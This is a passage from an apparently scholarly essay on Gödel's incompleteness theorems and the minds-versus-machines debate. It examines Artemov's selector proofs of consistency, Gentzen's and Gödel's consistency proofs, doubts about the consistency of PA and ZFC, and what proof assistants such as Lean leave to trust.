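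Feferman also applies the idea to minds and machines. In place of the usual mechanist thesis, he suggests that a finite number of open-ended schemes completely constrain mathematical thought. The schemes don't determine a set of theorems, because the theorems depend on which concepts people will adopt, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. He presents this as a rather speculative way to straddle Gödel's disjunction. He believes something like it, although he rejects mechanism about the mind as a whole.

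If he is right, the contest that Lucas proposed can't begin, because the mechanist has no complete system for Lucas to refute. But this doesn't show that people surpass machines. A machine could also use open-ended schemes and take new concepts from its surroundings, a possibility Feferman mentions in a footnote. And if some program could list every concept that people will ever adopt, together with the principles they accept about it, there would be a formal system after all, and the dispute would resume. Gödel's theorems don't settle whether such a program exists.

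Open-ended trust is also riskier than trust in PA. Feferman's example is the property of being feasibly computable, which a number has if somebody could actually count or compute up to it. Zero is feasible, and if a number is feasible, the next one seems to be too. Induction would then make every number feasible, which is absurd. So a person who accepts induction for every meaningful property still has to judge which apparent properties are meaningful, and she can get this wrong.

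### Trust in the previous theory

When Ruth moves from PA to PA₁, she is in the same position as PA⁺. She vouches for PA, but not for the reasoning she now uses. Her argument from truth has the same limitation. It shows that PA is sound by applying induction to truth for the language of arithmetic. To show in the same way that this new reasoning is sound, she needs a truth predicate for the larger language, and by Tarski's theorem she can't define that predicate within the larger language.

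She might try to collect everything she could reach by such steps into one theory U and trust it all at once. If she can identify a program that lists U, she can add reflection for U and get a stronger theory, so U didn't contain everything she could reach. If she can't identify such a program, she can't write down reflection for U.

Krajewski's essay in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020) lists our inability to prove our own consistency among the genuine consequences of Gödel's theorems. Ruth may still believe, perhaps correctly, that all her present reasoning is sound. But she can't arrive at that belief by reflecting on PA, no matter how many times she repeats the step.

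## Artemov's claim that arithmetic can verify its own consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts that PA doesn't prove Con(PA), but holds that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent, and that PA can prove the weaker claim. Lucas, Penrose and most of their critics agree that a consistent machine can't prove its own consistency. Artemov thinks they misread Gödel's second theorem, and that PA's ability to prove its own consistency refutes Lucas and Penrose's argument.

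### One sentence or a series

Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov identifies consistency with the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If PA is consistent, every member of the series is true, and PA can prove each one by a routine check. Adding the whole series to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) produces a stronger theory.

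Artemov explains the difference with nonstandard models. A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers form one, but other models also contain "nonstandard" numbers, which are greater than every ordinary number. Since PA doesn't prove Con(PA), there is a model in which Con(PA) is false. In that model, a nonstandard number satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", but no finite sequence of formulas corresponds to it. Real proofs are finite, so Artemov thinks these numbers have nothing to do with consistency. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from the unprovability of Con(PA) that PA can't prove its consistency.

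However, when logicians say that Con(PA) is true, they mean that it is true of the ordinary numbers, where Artemov agrees it is equivalent to the series. Another difficulty arises when we try to state in PA that the whole series holds. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, writes "every member of the series is true" as a sentence of arithmetic and shows that PA proves it equivalent to Con(PA). He offers this as evidence that the series expresses consistency. But it follows that PA can't prove that every member of the series is true, only that every member is *provable*.

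### Selector proofs

Artemov's best argument for counting this as a proof of consistency comes from ordinary mathematics. Complete induction is the principle that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. Mathematicians generally say that PA proves this principle, although PA has a separate instance for each formula and no single sentence that covers them all. Textbooks give a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of its instance, and the recipe clearly works for every formula.

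Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, turns this practice into a definition. A selector proof in PA of a series F(0), F(1), F(2), … has two parts:

- a selector, which is a computable function s that gives, for each n, a PA-proof of F(n)
- a verifier, which is a PA-proof of the sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of F(x)"

Artemov traces the idea to Hilbert, who wanted a consistency proof to provide an operation on derivations and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

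A question Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021 provides a simple example. It concerns a theory built by starting with PA, adding the sentence that PA is consistent, then adding the sentence that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on through all the finite stages. Any derivation in the combined theory uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage. The combined theory has an axiom that this stage is consistent, so it can prove that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. Vardi asked what was wrong with this as a consistency proof. Artemov answered that nothing was, although by Gödel's theorem the combined theory can't prove its own consistency sentence.

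In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) collects other series that have selector proofs in PA even though PA doesn't prove the corresponding general sentence. The table assumes that PA is sound.

| Series | PA proves each member | PA has a selector proof | PA proves "for every x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + 0 = n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Goodstein sequence from n reaches zero | Yes | Yes | No |
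| n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| n does not code a proof of □(0 = 1) | Yes | No | No |

So anyone who says that PA proves its own consistency should also say that it proves Goodstein's theorem, a standard example of a theorem PA doesn't prove. One could use "prove" this way, but then Artemov and his opponents may agree on which sentences PA proves and differ only about what to call a proof. The comparison with complete induction doesn't settle this, because complete induction, unlike consistency, can't be stated as a single sentence in PA's language.

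### How the selector works

Artemov first published his construction in 2019. The ordinary argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. This argument can't be formalized in PA, because PA can't define truth for its whole language. But PA can define truth for all sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, which depends on how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. For each n, there is a formula Trₙ, called a partial truth definition, such that PA proves Trₙ(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of complexity at most n.

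Given a number d that codes a PA-derivation D, the selector builds a proof of C(d) as follows.

1. Find an n large enough to cover every formula in D.
2. For each axiom in D, construct a PA-proof that it is true according to Trₙ.
3. Go through D line by line and, at each inference, construct a PA-proof that the conclusion is also true according to Trₙ.
4. Add a PA-proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ.
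5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

If d doesn't code a derivation, a routine check is enough to prove C(d). All these steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always produce a correct proof. PA therefore proves "for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of C(x)".

*The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) points out that the selector has to use different truth definitions for different derivations. If PA could prove that one fixed formula holds of every line of every derivation but not of 0 = 1, PA would prove Con(PA). More complex derivations need truth definitions of higher complexity, and proofs about these use more of PA's induction axioms. Each proof the selector produces uses finitely many axioms, but no finite set of axioms is enough for all the proofs.

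### Explicit reflection

For any particular number t and sentence F, PA proves "if t codes a proof of F, then F". This principle is called explicit reflection. It holds because, as in the first two steps of Cieślinski's argument for reflection, either t codes a proof of F, and PA proves F, or it doesn't, and PA can verify that. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this in a 1938 lecture, first published in 1995.

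Löb's theorem concerns □F → F, "if *some* number codes a proof of F, then F". A proof of this in PA would have to cover every t at once, and by Löb's theorem PA has such a proof only if it proves F. PA has no rule for Cieślinski's last step, from all the particular conditionals to the general one. As Gadsby notes, PA even proves that it proves every instance of explicit reflection, but it still can't use this to prove □F → F.

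Explicit reflection describes well what a mathematician does when she reads a proof, checks it and accepts the conclusion. PA can do the same. But people also say that whatever they go on to prove will be true, and explicit reflection doesn't cover this.

Explicit reflection also ensures that allowing selector proofs adds no new theorems to PA. If PA has a selector proof of a series, we can compute s(n) for any n, and PA then proves F(n) by explicit reflection. So every member of the series was already a theorem of PA.

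### Where the method stops

Artemov calls a selector proof compact if PA can prove that all the proofs s(0), s(1), s(2), … use axioms from one finite set W. PA proves uniform reflection for each finite set of its axioms, so if PA proves that every F(x) has a proof from W, it also proves "for every x, F(x)". Gadsby used this to show that a series has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves the general sentence. The logician Lev Beklemishev had asked which consistency proofs Gödel's second theorem rules out. Artemov answers that it rules out the compact ones, and his own proof is not compact.

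In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed a limit on proofs of the non-compact kind too. PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, or that any theory containing it is. The reason is clearest from a more general theorem that Gadsby proves. Let F(x) be any property that a computer can check. Then PA proves that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every x, PA proves F(x).
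- If PA is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x.

Suppose the first statement is true and PA is consistent. If F(x) failed for some x, PA could verify the failure and would be inconsistent, so F(x) holds for every x. Conversely, suppose the second statement is true and take any x. If F(x) holds, PA can verify it. If F(x) fails, then by the second statement PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(x).

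Now let F(x) mean that x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in some theory W. PA has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when it proves the conditional "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is PA + Con(PA), PA can't prove this conditional, because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. If W is PA itself, the conditional is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", and PA's ability to prove this tautology shouldn't reassure anyone that PA is consistent.

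Gadsby doesn't take a side on whether Artemov's proof shows that PA proves its consistency. The theorem allows some nontrivial results. For example, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still can't prove. However, a second layer of selectors doesn't let PA establish any more series.

### Whether it counts as a proof of consistency

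The second half of Gadsby's argument suggests a much simpler selector. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a PA-proof of C(x). If x does, the selector adds a short derivation of C(x) to that proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this selector always works. Artemov agrees that it meets his definition for the series but denies that it proves consistency, because in the second case it supplies a "fake proof". He therefore also requires an informal argument for why a given derivation can't end in a contradiction.

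One objection is that this brings in an informal judgement. Artemov replies that the usual view needs one too, because logicians dismiss the provable consistency sentence built from Rosser's formula as contrived. The reply is fair, although the derivability conditions provide a formal test that excludes Rosser's formula. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, proposes a stricter definition that the simple selector doesn't meet. It requires the selector to find the finite set of axioms that a derivation uses and then use a proof that this set is consistent.

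The stricter definition still isn't strict enough, because it lets an inconsistent theory have a selector proof of its own consistency. Grobner shows that every theory that extends PA in the same language meets the definition, as do the set theory ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and its extensions. The theorem doesn't assume that the theory is consistent, so it covers PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. In that theory, the single line "0 = 1" is a derivation. The selector's proof for this derivation shows that the line is true according to Trₙ, because it is an axiom, and that 0 = 1 isn't true according to Trₙ, which PA already proves. The proof concludes that the derivation doesn't contain 0 = 1. The steps are the same as in Artemov's construction for PA, and PA proves that they always produce a correct proof in the enlarged theory.

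Artemov answers such worries by saying that the informal proof comes first, and that it fails if the theory is inconsistent. Formalising it is only a check that it uses no assumptions from outside the theory. He grants that the proof's value depends on how much one already trusts the theory, but he claims to have removed the need to trust a stronger theory, then a still stronger one, and so on.

This is a reasonable description of what someone gains if she already accepts the axioms of PA. She can see, using no other axioms, why any particular derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. A person who doubts PA gains very little. Artemov also suggests that a person no longer has to trust infinitely many derivations, because she can check one finite certificate, the selector and its verifier. But PA with 0 = 1 added also has a certificate that would pass the check.

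It is also unclear how much of the mathematics is new. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and Artemov describes his own proof as a formalised, explicit version of Mostowski's. When Mikhail Katz asked whether Mostowski's theorem already counts as a consistency proof, Artemov answered that its formal version establishes only that PA-proofs *exist*, so one needs □F → F to derive the individual statements. A selector gives the proofs themselves, and explicit reflection is then enough. The difference is real but small because, as Gadsby points out, if PA proves that every F(x) has a proof, one can define a selector that searches for the first such proof.

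Logicians on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list raised similar doubts when the first paper appeared. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, hadn't worked through the construction but thought that this kind of thing had been known for a long time. He recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued for the same conclusion using Rosser's formulas, and that he had found the argument unconvincing. In another post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a critic who signed as Riki called the statement that PA proves every C(x) a very weak notion, comparable to consistency in Rosser's sense. Artemov objected that he had used this statement only as a technical device and had himself argued that it wasn't the answer. Riki replied that Artemov's actual proposal was simply an informal proof of the informal version of that statement. Gadsby's later theorem supports Riki by showing that PA proves the formal statement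 equivalent to a triviality.

### What this means for Lucas and Penrose

Artemov says that Lucas and Penrose think machines have a blind spot about their own consistency, and that selector proofs show machines don't have one. This does weaken one simple argument, that I have an advantage over any consistent machine because I know I am consistent and it can't prove that it is. If I mean only that I can check any particular proof of mine and establish that it doesn't end in 0 = 1, PA can do the same for its own proofs. To claim an advantage, I have to say I know something about all my proofs at once.

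But Lucas's main argument doesn't depend on how best to express consistency. He needs an arithmetical sentence that he can see is true and that the machine can't prove. Con(S) is still such a sentence if he knows that S is consistent, because its quantifier ranges over the ordinary numbers when he asserts it. Selector proofs add no theorems to S, so they don't help the machine prove Con(S). If Artemov's informal argument convinces a reader that PA is consistent, she can conclude that Con(PA), which PA can't prove, is true of the ordinary numbers.

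This doesn't make Lucas's argument against mechanism succeed either, though he would welcome it. The reader has only gone beyond PA, as PA⁺ does. To refute mechanism, Lucas must know that a machine that matches *him* is consistent, and as Putnam objected, he may not know this. Artemov's result doesn't give mechanists a better reply than Putnam's.

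## Why mathematicians believe that arithmetic and set theory are consistent

Putnam objected that Lucas can't assert a machine's Gödel sentence until he knows the machine is consistent. Most mathematicians are sure PA is consistent, and nearly as sure about ZFC. If their confidence comes from a proof, the proof uses a principle the system lacks, and a doubter can ask why they trust that principle. If it comes from evidence, such as a century of use without a contradiction, they could still be wrong.

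In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed writing mathematics as formal systems and then proving, beyond doubt, that no derivation in them ends in a contradiction. The proof was to be "finitary", dealing only with strings of symbols that a person could write down and inspect. Logicians usually identify such reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which allows induction only for properties that a computer can check. The second incompleteness theorem defeated this plan, because PA can reproduce everything PRA proves. According to Artemov, Gödel nonetheless told Gerald Sacks in the early 1970s that Hilbert's programme was very much alive. It survives in a weaker form, as a search for principles that go beyond PRA but seem more evident than PA. Edward Nelson, who doubted even exponentiation, argues in *Hilbert's Mistake* that Hilbert should have asked whether mathematics is consistent,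 instead of asking for a proof that it is.

### The natural numbers as a model

The usual argument that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its rules preserve truth. Levy (2021), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, traces this argument to the intuition that people have a clear notion of a natural number, given by zero and "the next number" and nothing else, so every statement about all the numbers is either true or false.

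Induction is the doubtful part. PA allows induction on properties that a computer can check, such as whether a number is prime, but also on properties such as "program n halts on every input", which no computer can check in general, and on far more complicated ones. The argument works only if each of these properties definitely holds or fails for each number. Its formal version uses second-order arithmetic, which is much stronger than PA, so it won't persuade anyone who already doubts PA.

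Some doubters say a human mind can't survey an infinite collection. Levy replies that no human or computer could survey the numbers below a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) either. So anyone who thinks every statement about those numbers is true or false already trusts a notion that goes beyond what people can inspect. This is a good answer to people who object only to infinity, but Nelson, who also doubted very large finite numbers, could accept the comparison and keep all his doubts.

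### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent without assuming that its axioms are true. He used the ordinals below ε₀. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) presents these ordinals as nested lists, so that a reader needs no theory of infinite sets. In one such notation, each ordinal is a finite list of smaller ordinals with the largest first.

| List | Ordinal |
|---|---|
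| | 0 |
| (()) | 1 |
| (()) | 2 |
| ((())) | ω |
| ((())) | ω + 1 |
| ((()) (())) | ω·2 |
| ((())) | ω² |

Of two lists, the one with the larger entry at the first place where they differ is the larger ordinal. If one list continues the other, the longer one is larger.

Here is the beginning of a descending sequence:

ω², ω·3 + 2, ω·3 + 1, ω·3, ω·2 + 1000, ω·2 + 999, …

The step from ω·3 to ω·2 + 1000 lengthens the list from 3 entries to 1,002. But the sequence can then stay at or above ω·2 for at most 1,000 more steps, and the lost ω can never return. A large number like 1,000 can appear this way at most twice more, so the sequence must eventually reach 0.

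Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and described a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. For example, if a derivation uses induction to prove φ(3), the procedure can instead start from φ(0) and apply the induction step three times. It can also replace a complicated lemma with several simpler ones. The new derivation may be enormously longer, but its ordinal is smaller. If PA proved 0 = 1, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

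PRA can verify everything in this proof except the last claim. For any particular ordinal below ε₀, PA can prove that every descent from it ends, but it can't prove this for all of them at once. Baez (2011) points out in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that PRA with Gentzen's principle is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, so the proof doesn't just assume PA plus something more. But if PA is inconsistent, Gentzen's combination is too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lucas, who relied on this proof, admitted that the principles it takes from outside PA must also be consistent.

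It is easy to see that every descent from ω² ends. For higher ordinals, mathematicians show that if every descent from α ends, so does every descent from ω^α, and repeat this step to approach ε₀. Each repetition uses induction on a more complicated property, the kind of induction that a critic of PA doubts. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, as saying that the certainty this reasoning gives is "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician". Bourbaki added that similar proofs for the real numbers or for much of set theory would be important progress. Logicians have since found such proofs for the theory of real numbers and for a substantial part of ZFC.

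### Gödel's functions of functions

Gödel published a different proof in 1958. It replaces each "there is" with a function that finds the number in question. "For every x there is a y such that A(x, y)" becomes "there is a function f such that A(x, f(x)) for every x". More complicated statements require functions that take other functions as inputs, and so on. Gödel showed that whenever PA without the law of excluded middle proves a statement, one can write down suitable functions and verify that they work in a system of equations without quantifiers. The statement 0 = 1 is its own translation, so if the system of equations is consistent, so is this version of PA. PRA can prove that if this version is consistent, full PA is too.

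Gödel's proof requires confidence that every calculation with these functions ends. Explaining what a function of functions is requires speaking of all the functions it could take as inputs, and a strict finitist wouldn't accept that. Levy therefore thinks that a person who rejects the natural numbers as a definite totality should doubt PA's consistency unless she accepts Gentzen's induction or Gödel's functions. Goodstein, a finitist whose theorem about sequences PA can't prove, did doubt PA's consistency.

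### Voevodsky's doubts

On 25 September 2010, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky gave a lecture, *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?*, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He said he seriously suspected that someone might find a contradiction in PA. On his slide, he stated Gödel's second theorem as the claim that it is impossible to prove any system as strong as PA consistent. Tennant (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, objected that Gödel had shown only that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Franks (2011), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that Voevodsky had acknowledged the difference and tried to defend the stronger reading.

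A post called *Voevodsky* on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list gives Voevodsky's reasons for questioning whether arithmetic is consistent. He doubted whether people understand induction on properties that no computer can check, and whether every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends. The writer doesn't share these doubts but considers them coherent. Franks connects them with André Weil's joke that Gentzen proved the consistency of induction up to ω by using induction up to ε₀. The joke leaves out that induction in Peano arithmetic applies to every property its language can express, while Gentzen needed the longer induction only for simple properties.

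Voevodsky also suggested, to Franks's surprise, that the most likely explanation of Gödel's theorem is that PA is inconsistent. The theorem doesn't support this idea. PA can prove Con(PA) if and only if PA is inconsistent, and nobody has found a proof of Con(PA) in PA.

### Nelson's claim

A year later Nelson announced that he could derive a contradiction in PA and even in a small part of PRA. He had long thought that induction was circular. For example, the rules for exponents are supposed to turn a tall tower of exponents, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, into an ordinary numeral after enough steps. But in general one can express how many steps are enough only with another such tower, so the argument that the rules work assumes that towers name numbers. This circularity is a reason to withhold belief in PRA, but it isn't a contradiction in PRA.

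To derive a contradiction in arithmetic, Nelson used the surprise examination, the puzzle that also led to the knower paradox. A number is complex, in the sense used here, if no program of length ℓ or less prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent theory, if ℓ is large enough, the theory never proves that any particular number is complex. If it did, a short program could search through the theory's proofs, find one of this kind and print the number, which then wouldn't be complex. Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had turned this into a new proof of Gödel's second theorem by treating how many numbers in a certain range are complex like the day of the exam. Their argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that a theory proves its own consistency. Nelson hoped to get the same contradiction using only the consistency of proofs of limited complexity, which a weak theory can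 establish.

Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found the mistake. If Chaitin's program searches all proofs, it may find one that exceeds the limit, and Nelson must then assume that the whole theory is consistent. If it searches only proofs within the limit, the program has to contain a description of that limit. Nelson's argument uses more than 2^ℓ different limits, so some of their descriptions are too long to fit in a program of length ℓ. Nelson at first disagreed, but he conceded that Tao was right on 1 October, four days after Baez wrote about the claim. In *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) withdrew the claim and added that the consistency of PA was still an open problem.

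Nelson went back to work the next day. His unfinished *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015) appeared after his death with an afterword by Sam Buss and Tao, who believe that PA is consistent. They found that his revised plan, too, is uncertain at a step that seems to require assuming a theory's consistency. Nelson had spent twenty-five years on his first proof, and experts found the error within days. The episode gives some evidence that PA is consistent, since it shows that capable people have tried hard to find a contradiction, but it gives little evidence about other kinds of contradiction.

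### What a sceptic can still demand

Chow asks whether the consistency of PA is an open problem. It isn't by the standards mathematicians apply to other theorems, because they have several proofs of it and accept the principles behind those proofs in the rest of mathematics. A sceptic can still demand a proof that uses only principles weaker than PA. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof if these principles are all provable in PA. Artemov's selector proofs don't help someone who doubts PA.

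Someone who doubts that PA is consistent can't easily confine her doubts to logic. Undergraduates learn in analysis that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. This theorem, together with a weak theory of computable sets of numbers, implies all the axioms of PA. So if PA is inconsistent, the theorem contradicts that weak theory. The sceptic also has to state her doubt carefully, because "PA is consistent" is a claim about all finite derivations, and Levy argues that someone who rejects the totality of numbers can't assume that this claim is either true or false.

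### Use without contradiction

Many people would give the simpler reason that mathematicians have used these axioms for a long time without finding a contradiction. Levy rejects this reason. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but mathematicians still don't regard it as established. Levy also cites the set theorist Joel David Hamkins's point that the negation of Fermat's last theorem is inconsistent with the usual axioms, even though clever people tried to refute it for centuries before Andrew Wiles succeeded.

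This is a good reason not to call consistency proved, but it isn't a reason to ignore the evidence. Many clever people failed to refute the negation of Fermat's last theorem, but they also had other evidence against it, including proofs of the theorem for many exponents. In *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, an online discussion, one commenter put the probability that PA is consistent at about 0.995 and that ZF is consistent at 0.99. The figures are guesses, but it makes sense to give ZF the lower one, because any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZF.

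### Sets in stages

The reason to believe ZFC is consistent that most resembles the appeal to the natural numbers is a picture of sets built in stages. The first stage contains no sets. Each later stage contains every set whose members all appeared earlier, so the second stage has only the empty set, the third has the empty set and the set containing it, and so on through the transfinite ordinals. This picture explains why the known paradoxes don't arise. Russell, for example, derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. In this picture no set is a member of itself, so Russell's set would have to contain every set. It could appear only after every other stage, and there is no such stage. Levy quotes Michael Dummett, who says that most people believe ZF is consistent because they think they have "a perhaps hazily conceived intuitive model".

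Two of this model's assumptions are harder to trust than the rest. The first is that all the subsets of an infinite set form a definite collection. The second is that the stages continue far enough to satisfy the axiom of replacement, which says roughly that if one replaces each member of a set with some other set, the results form a set. The stages before ω + ω are enough to satisfy every other axiom. Zermelo published most of the axioms in 1908 but described the full hierarchy only in 1930, so mathematicians were partly using the hierarchy to justify axioms they had already accepted.

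Levy divides the picture into separate intuitions. A clear notion of an arbitrary infinite sequence of choices supports second-order arithmetic, and a clear notion of an arbitrary function supports third-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of sets of numbers. He finds the second notion convincing, with some ambivalence, but is sceptical that people have a clear notion of an arbitrary ordinal. He also holds that nobody can accept only part of an intuition. The notion of an arbitrary function includes the axiom of choice, because a function may make its choices independently, so anyone who doubts that axiom should also doubt that third-order arithmetic is consistent. Gentzen doubted the consistency of second-order arithmetic.

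Levy's conclusion depends on his refusal to count evidence. A mathematician who finds talk of arbitrary functions unclear can still notice that third-order arithmetic has produced no contradiction, and believe for that reason that it never will.

### Relative consistency and large cardinals

A relative consistency proof shows that one theory is consistent if another is. Gödel proved in the late 1930s that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the number of real numbers. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC with the negation of the continuum hypothesis. Both proofs can be carried out in PRA, so even Hilbert would have accepted them. They show that these additions carry no extra risk of contradiction, but they give no reason to believe that ZF itself is consistent.

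Large cardinal axioms add to the risk of inconsistency. The weakest of the standard ones is that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the operations of ZFC can't reach it from below. If one exists, the sets formed before that stage satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. Set theorists have described a long series of stronger axioms, and each typically implies that the weaker ones are consistent. Whenever they have determined the strengths of two natural axioms, the two have been comparable, although no theorem guarantees this.

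Theories with other origins fit into the same order. Robert Solovay and Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent exactly if there is no contradiction in a certain theory where every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. W. Hugh Woodin showed that ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent exactly if there is no contradiction in ZF plus the axiom that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind. A contradiction in these large cardinal axioms would therefore also appear in theories that people study for other reasons, so they have more chances to notice it.

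Woodin argues that the absence of contradictions is evidence that the axioms are true, not just consistent. The claim that nobody will ever derive a contradiction from infinitely many Woodin cardinals is a definite prediction about the physical world, and he thinks the truth of the axioms would best explain its continued success. But their consistency would explain it just as well, and consistent axioms can be false, as PA with ¬Con(PA) shows. The prediction would also succeed if the axioms were inconsistent but the shortest derivation of a contradiction were too long for anyone to write down. Woodin's argument is therefore a better reason to expect no contradictions in practice than to believe in the cardinals.

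### Systems that failed

Experts have also trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

| System | Proposed | Contradiction published or communicated |
|---|---|---|
| Frege's foundation for arithmetic | 1893 | Russell, 1902 |
| Church's foundation for logic | 1932–33 | Kleene and Rosser, 1935 |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 |
| ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal | Late 1960s | Kunen, 1971 |

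Gottlob Frege relied on the principle that every property determines a set. He had an intuition behind it, as Levy requires, but the principle leads to Russell's paradox. Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine knew about the paradox and designed their systems to avoid it. Church's students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that his system proved everything, though a consistent part of it survives as the lambda calculus. Quine's system was also inconsistent, and Hao Wang later repaired it.

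William Reinhardt proposed the last of these axioms. Under it, the universe of sets can be mapped into itself in a way that preserves the truth of every statement but moves some sets. This looked like a natural next step to people who worked with large cardinals. Kenneth Kunen refuted it using the axiom of choice, but nobody has yet found a contradiction without that axiom.

All these contradictions were found within ten years, while ZFC has lasted about a century. That favours ZFC, although four cases is a small sample and can include only contradictions that people have found. Frege's case is also a problem for Levy's view that only proof and intuition justify belief, because Frege's intuition seemed reliable until Russell's letter arrived. Someone who now prefers the picture of sets formed in stages is relying partly on its better record, which is the kind of evidence Levy excludes.

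### What a proof assistant leaves to trust

Having a computer check the proofs doesn't avoid these questions. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that mathematicians have long defined a proof as a sequence of formal steps but don't publish proofs in that form. Proof assistants let them produce and check such formal proofs. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from Lean's rules.

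Those rules could be inconsistent. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction in an early version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, which is related to Lean's logic. That version had a type of all types. Lean avoids this problem by having an infinite series of universes, each belonging to the next. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic, as it was then, is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for every natural number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. So anyone who trusts everything Lean could accept is trusting somewhat more than ZFC.

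Voevodsky recommended constructive type theory, the family of systems that Lean's logic comes from, because he considered it more robust against contradictions. According to the post *"Salvaging" Voevodsky's talk*, it has practical advantages, but there is no apparent reason why it would handle an unknown contradiction too large for anyone to reach better than ordinary logic would.

The kernel may also contain errors. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues reported in 2020 that developers of Coq, a similar program, had found about one critical bug a year. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, and the computer and compiler have to work correctly. People can reduce these risks by running independent checkers, but not the risk that the logic itself is inconsistent, since every checker that follows the same rules would accept the same contradiction.

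Krajewski used Quine's set theory NF as an example of a system nobody knew to be consistent. Randall Holmes had claimed for years to have a consistency proof, but it was so intricate that other logicians hesitated to accept it. In 2024 Sky Wilshaw finished verifying it in Lean. Trust in the proof now depends much less on Holmes having avoided mistakes and more on what Lean assumes.

Accepting a computer-checked proof that a theory is inconsistent takes far less trust than accepting that the theory is consistent. Nelson planned to write out an explicit derivation of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic for a computer to verify. If he had succeeded, even someone with no opinion about whether the axioms are true could have confirmed that they are inconsistent.

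### Grounds a machine could have

A machine could use nearly all of these grounds. It can prove Con(PA) in ZFC, carry out the relative consistency proofs, and follow Gentzen's argument if it accepts that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends. It can also search for contradictions faster than people do, keep a record of the systems that failed, and raise its estimate that PA is consistent as the search continues to find no contradiction. Like the people who use these methods, it would be judging PA or ZFC using assumptions or evidence beyond the system's own axioms.

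It is harder to tell whether a machine could have an intuition of the natural numbers. If having it means accepting certain principles without proof and reasoning well with them, a machine can do that too. Gödel and Penrose thought that mathematical understanding involves more, and they may be right. But the ability to prove that PA is consistent doesn't distinguish a person who sees that PA's axioms are true from a machine with second-order arithmetic built in, because both can prove it.

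Neither a mathematician nor a machine could use methods like Gentzen's to justify everything it accepts. Gentzen needed an exact description of Peano arithmetic before he could assign ordinals to its derivations, and no mathematician has such a description of all her own mathematical reasoning. She does have a record of how often her past proofs turned out to be correct, and a machine can keep one too. Both records will include some mistaken proofs.

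## Do real people meet the conditions of Löb's theorem?

A mathematician who remembers publishing a mistaken proof still expects her next proof to be right. Löb's theorem limits her trust in herself only if her beliefs meet its conditions. The logician Raymond Smullyan restated those conditions for people in his 1986 conference paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* and turned their consequences into puzzles in his book *Forever Undecided*.

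### Smullyan's reasoners

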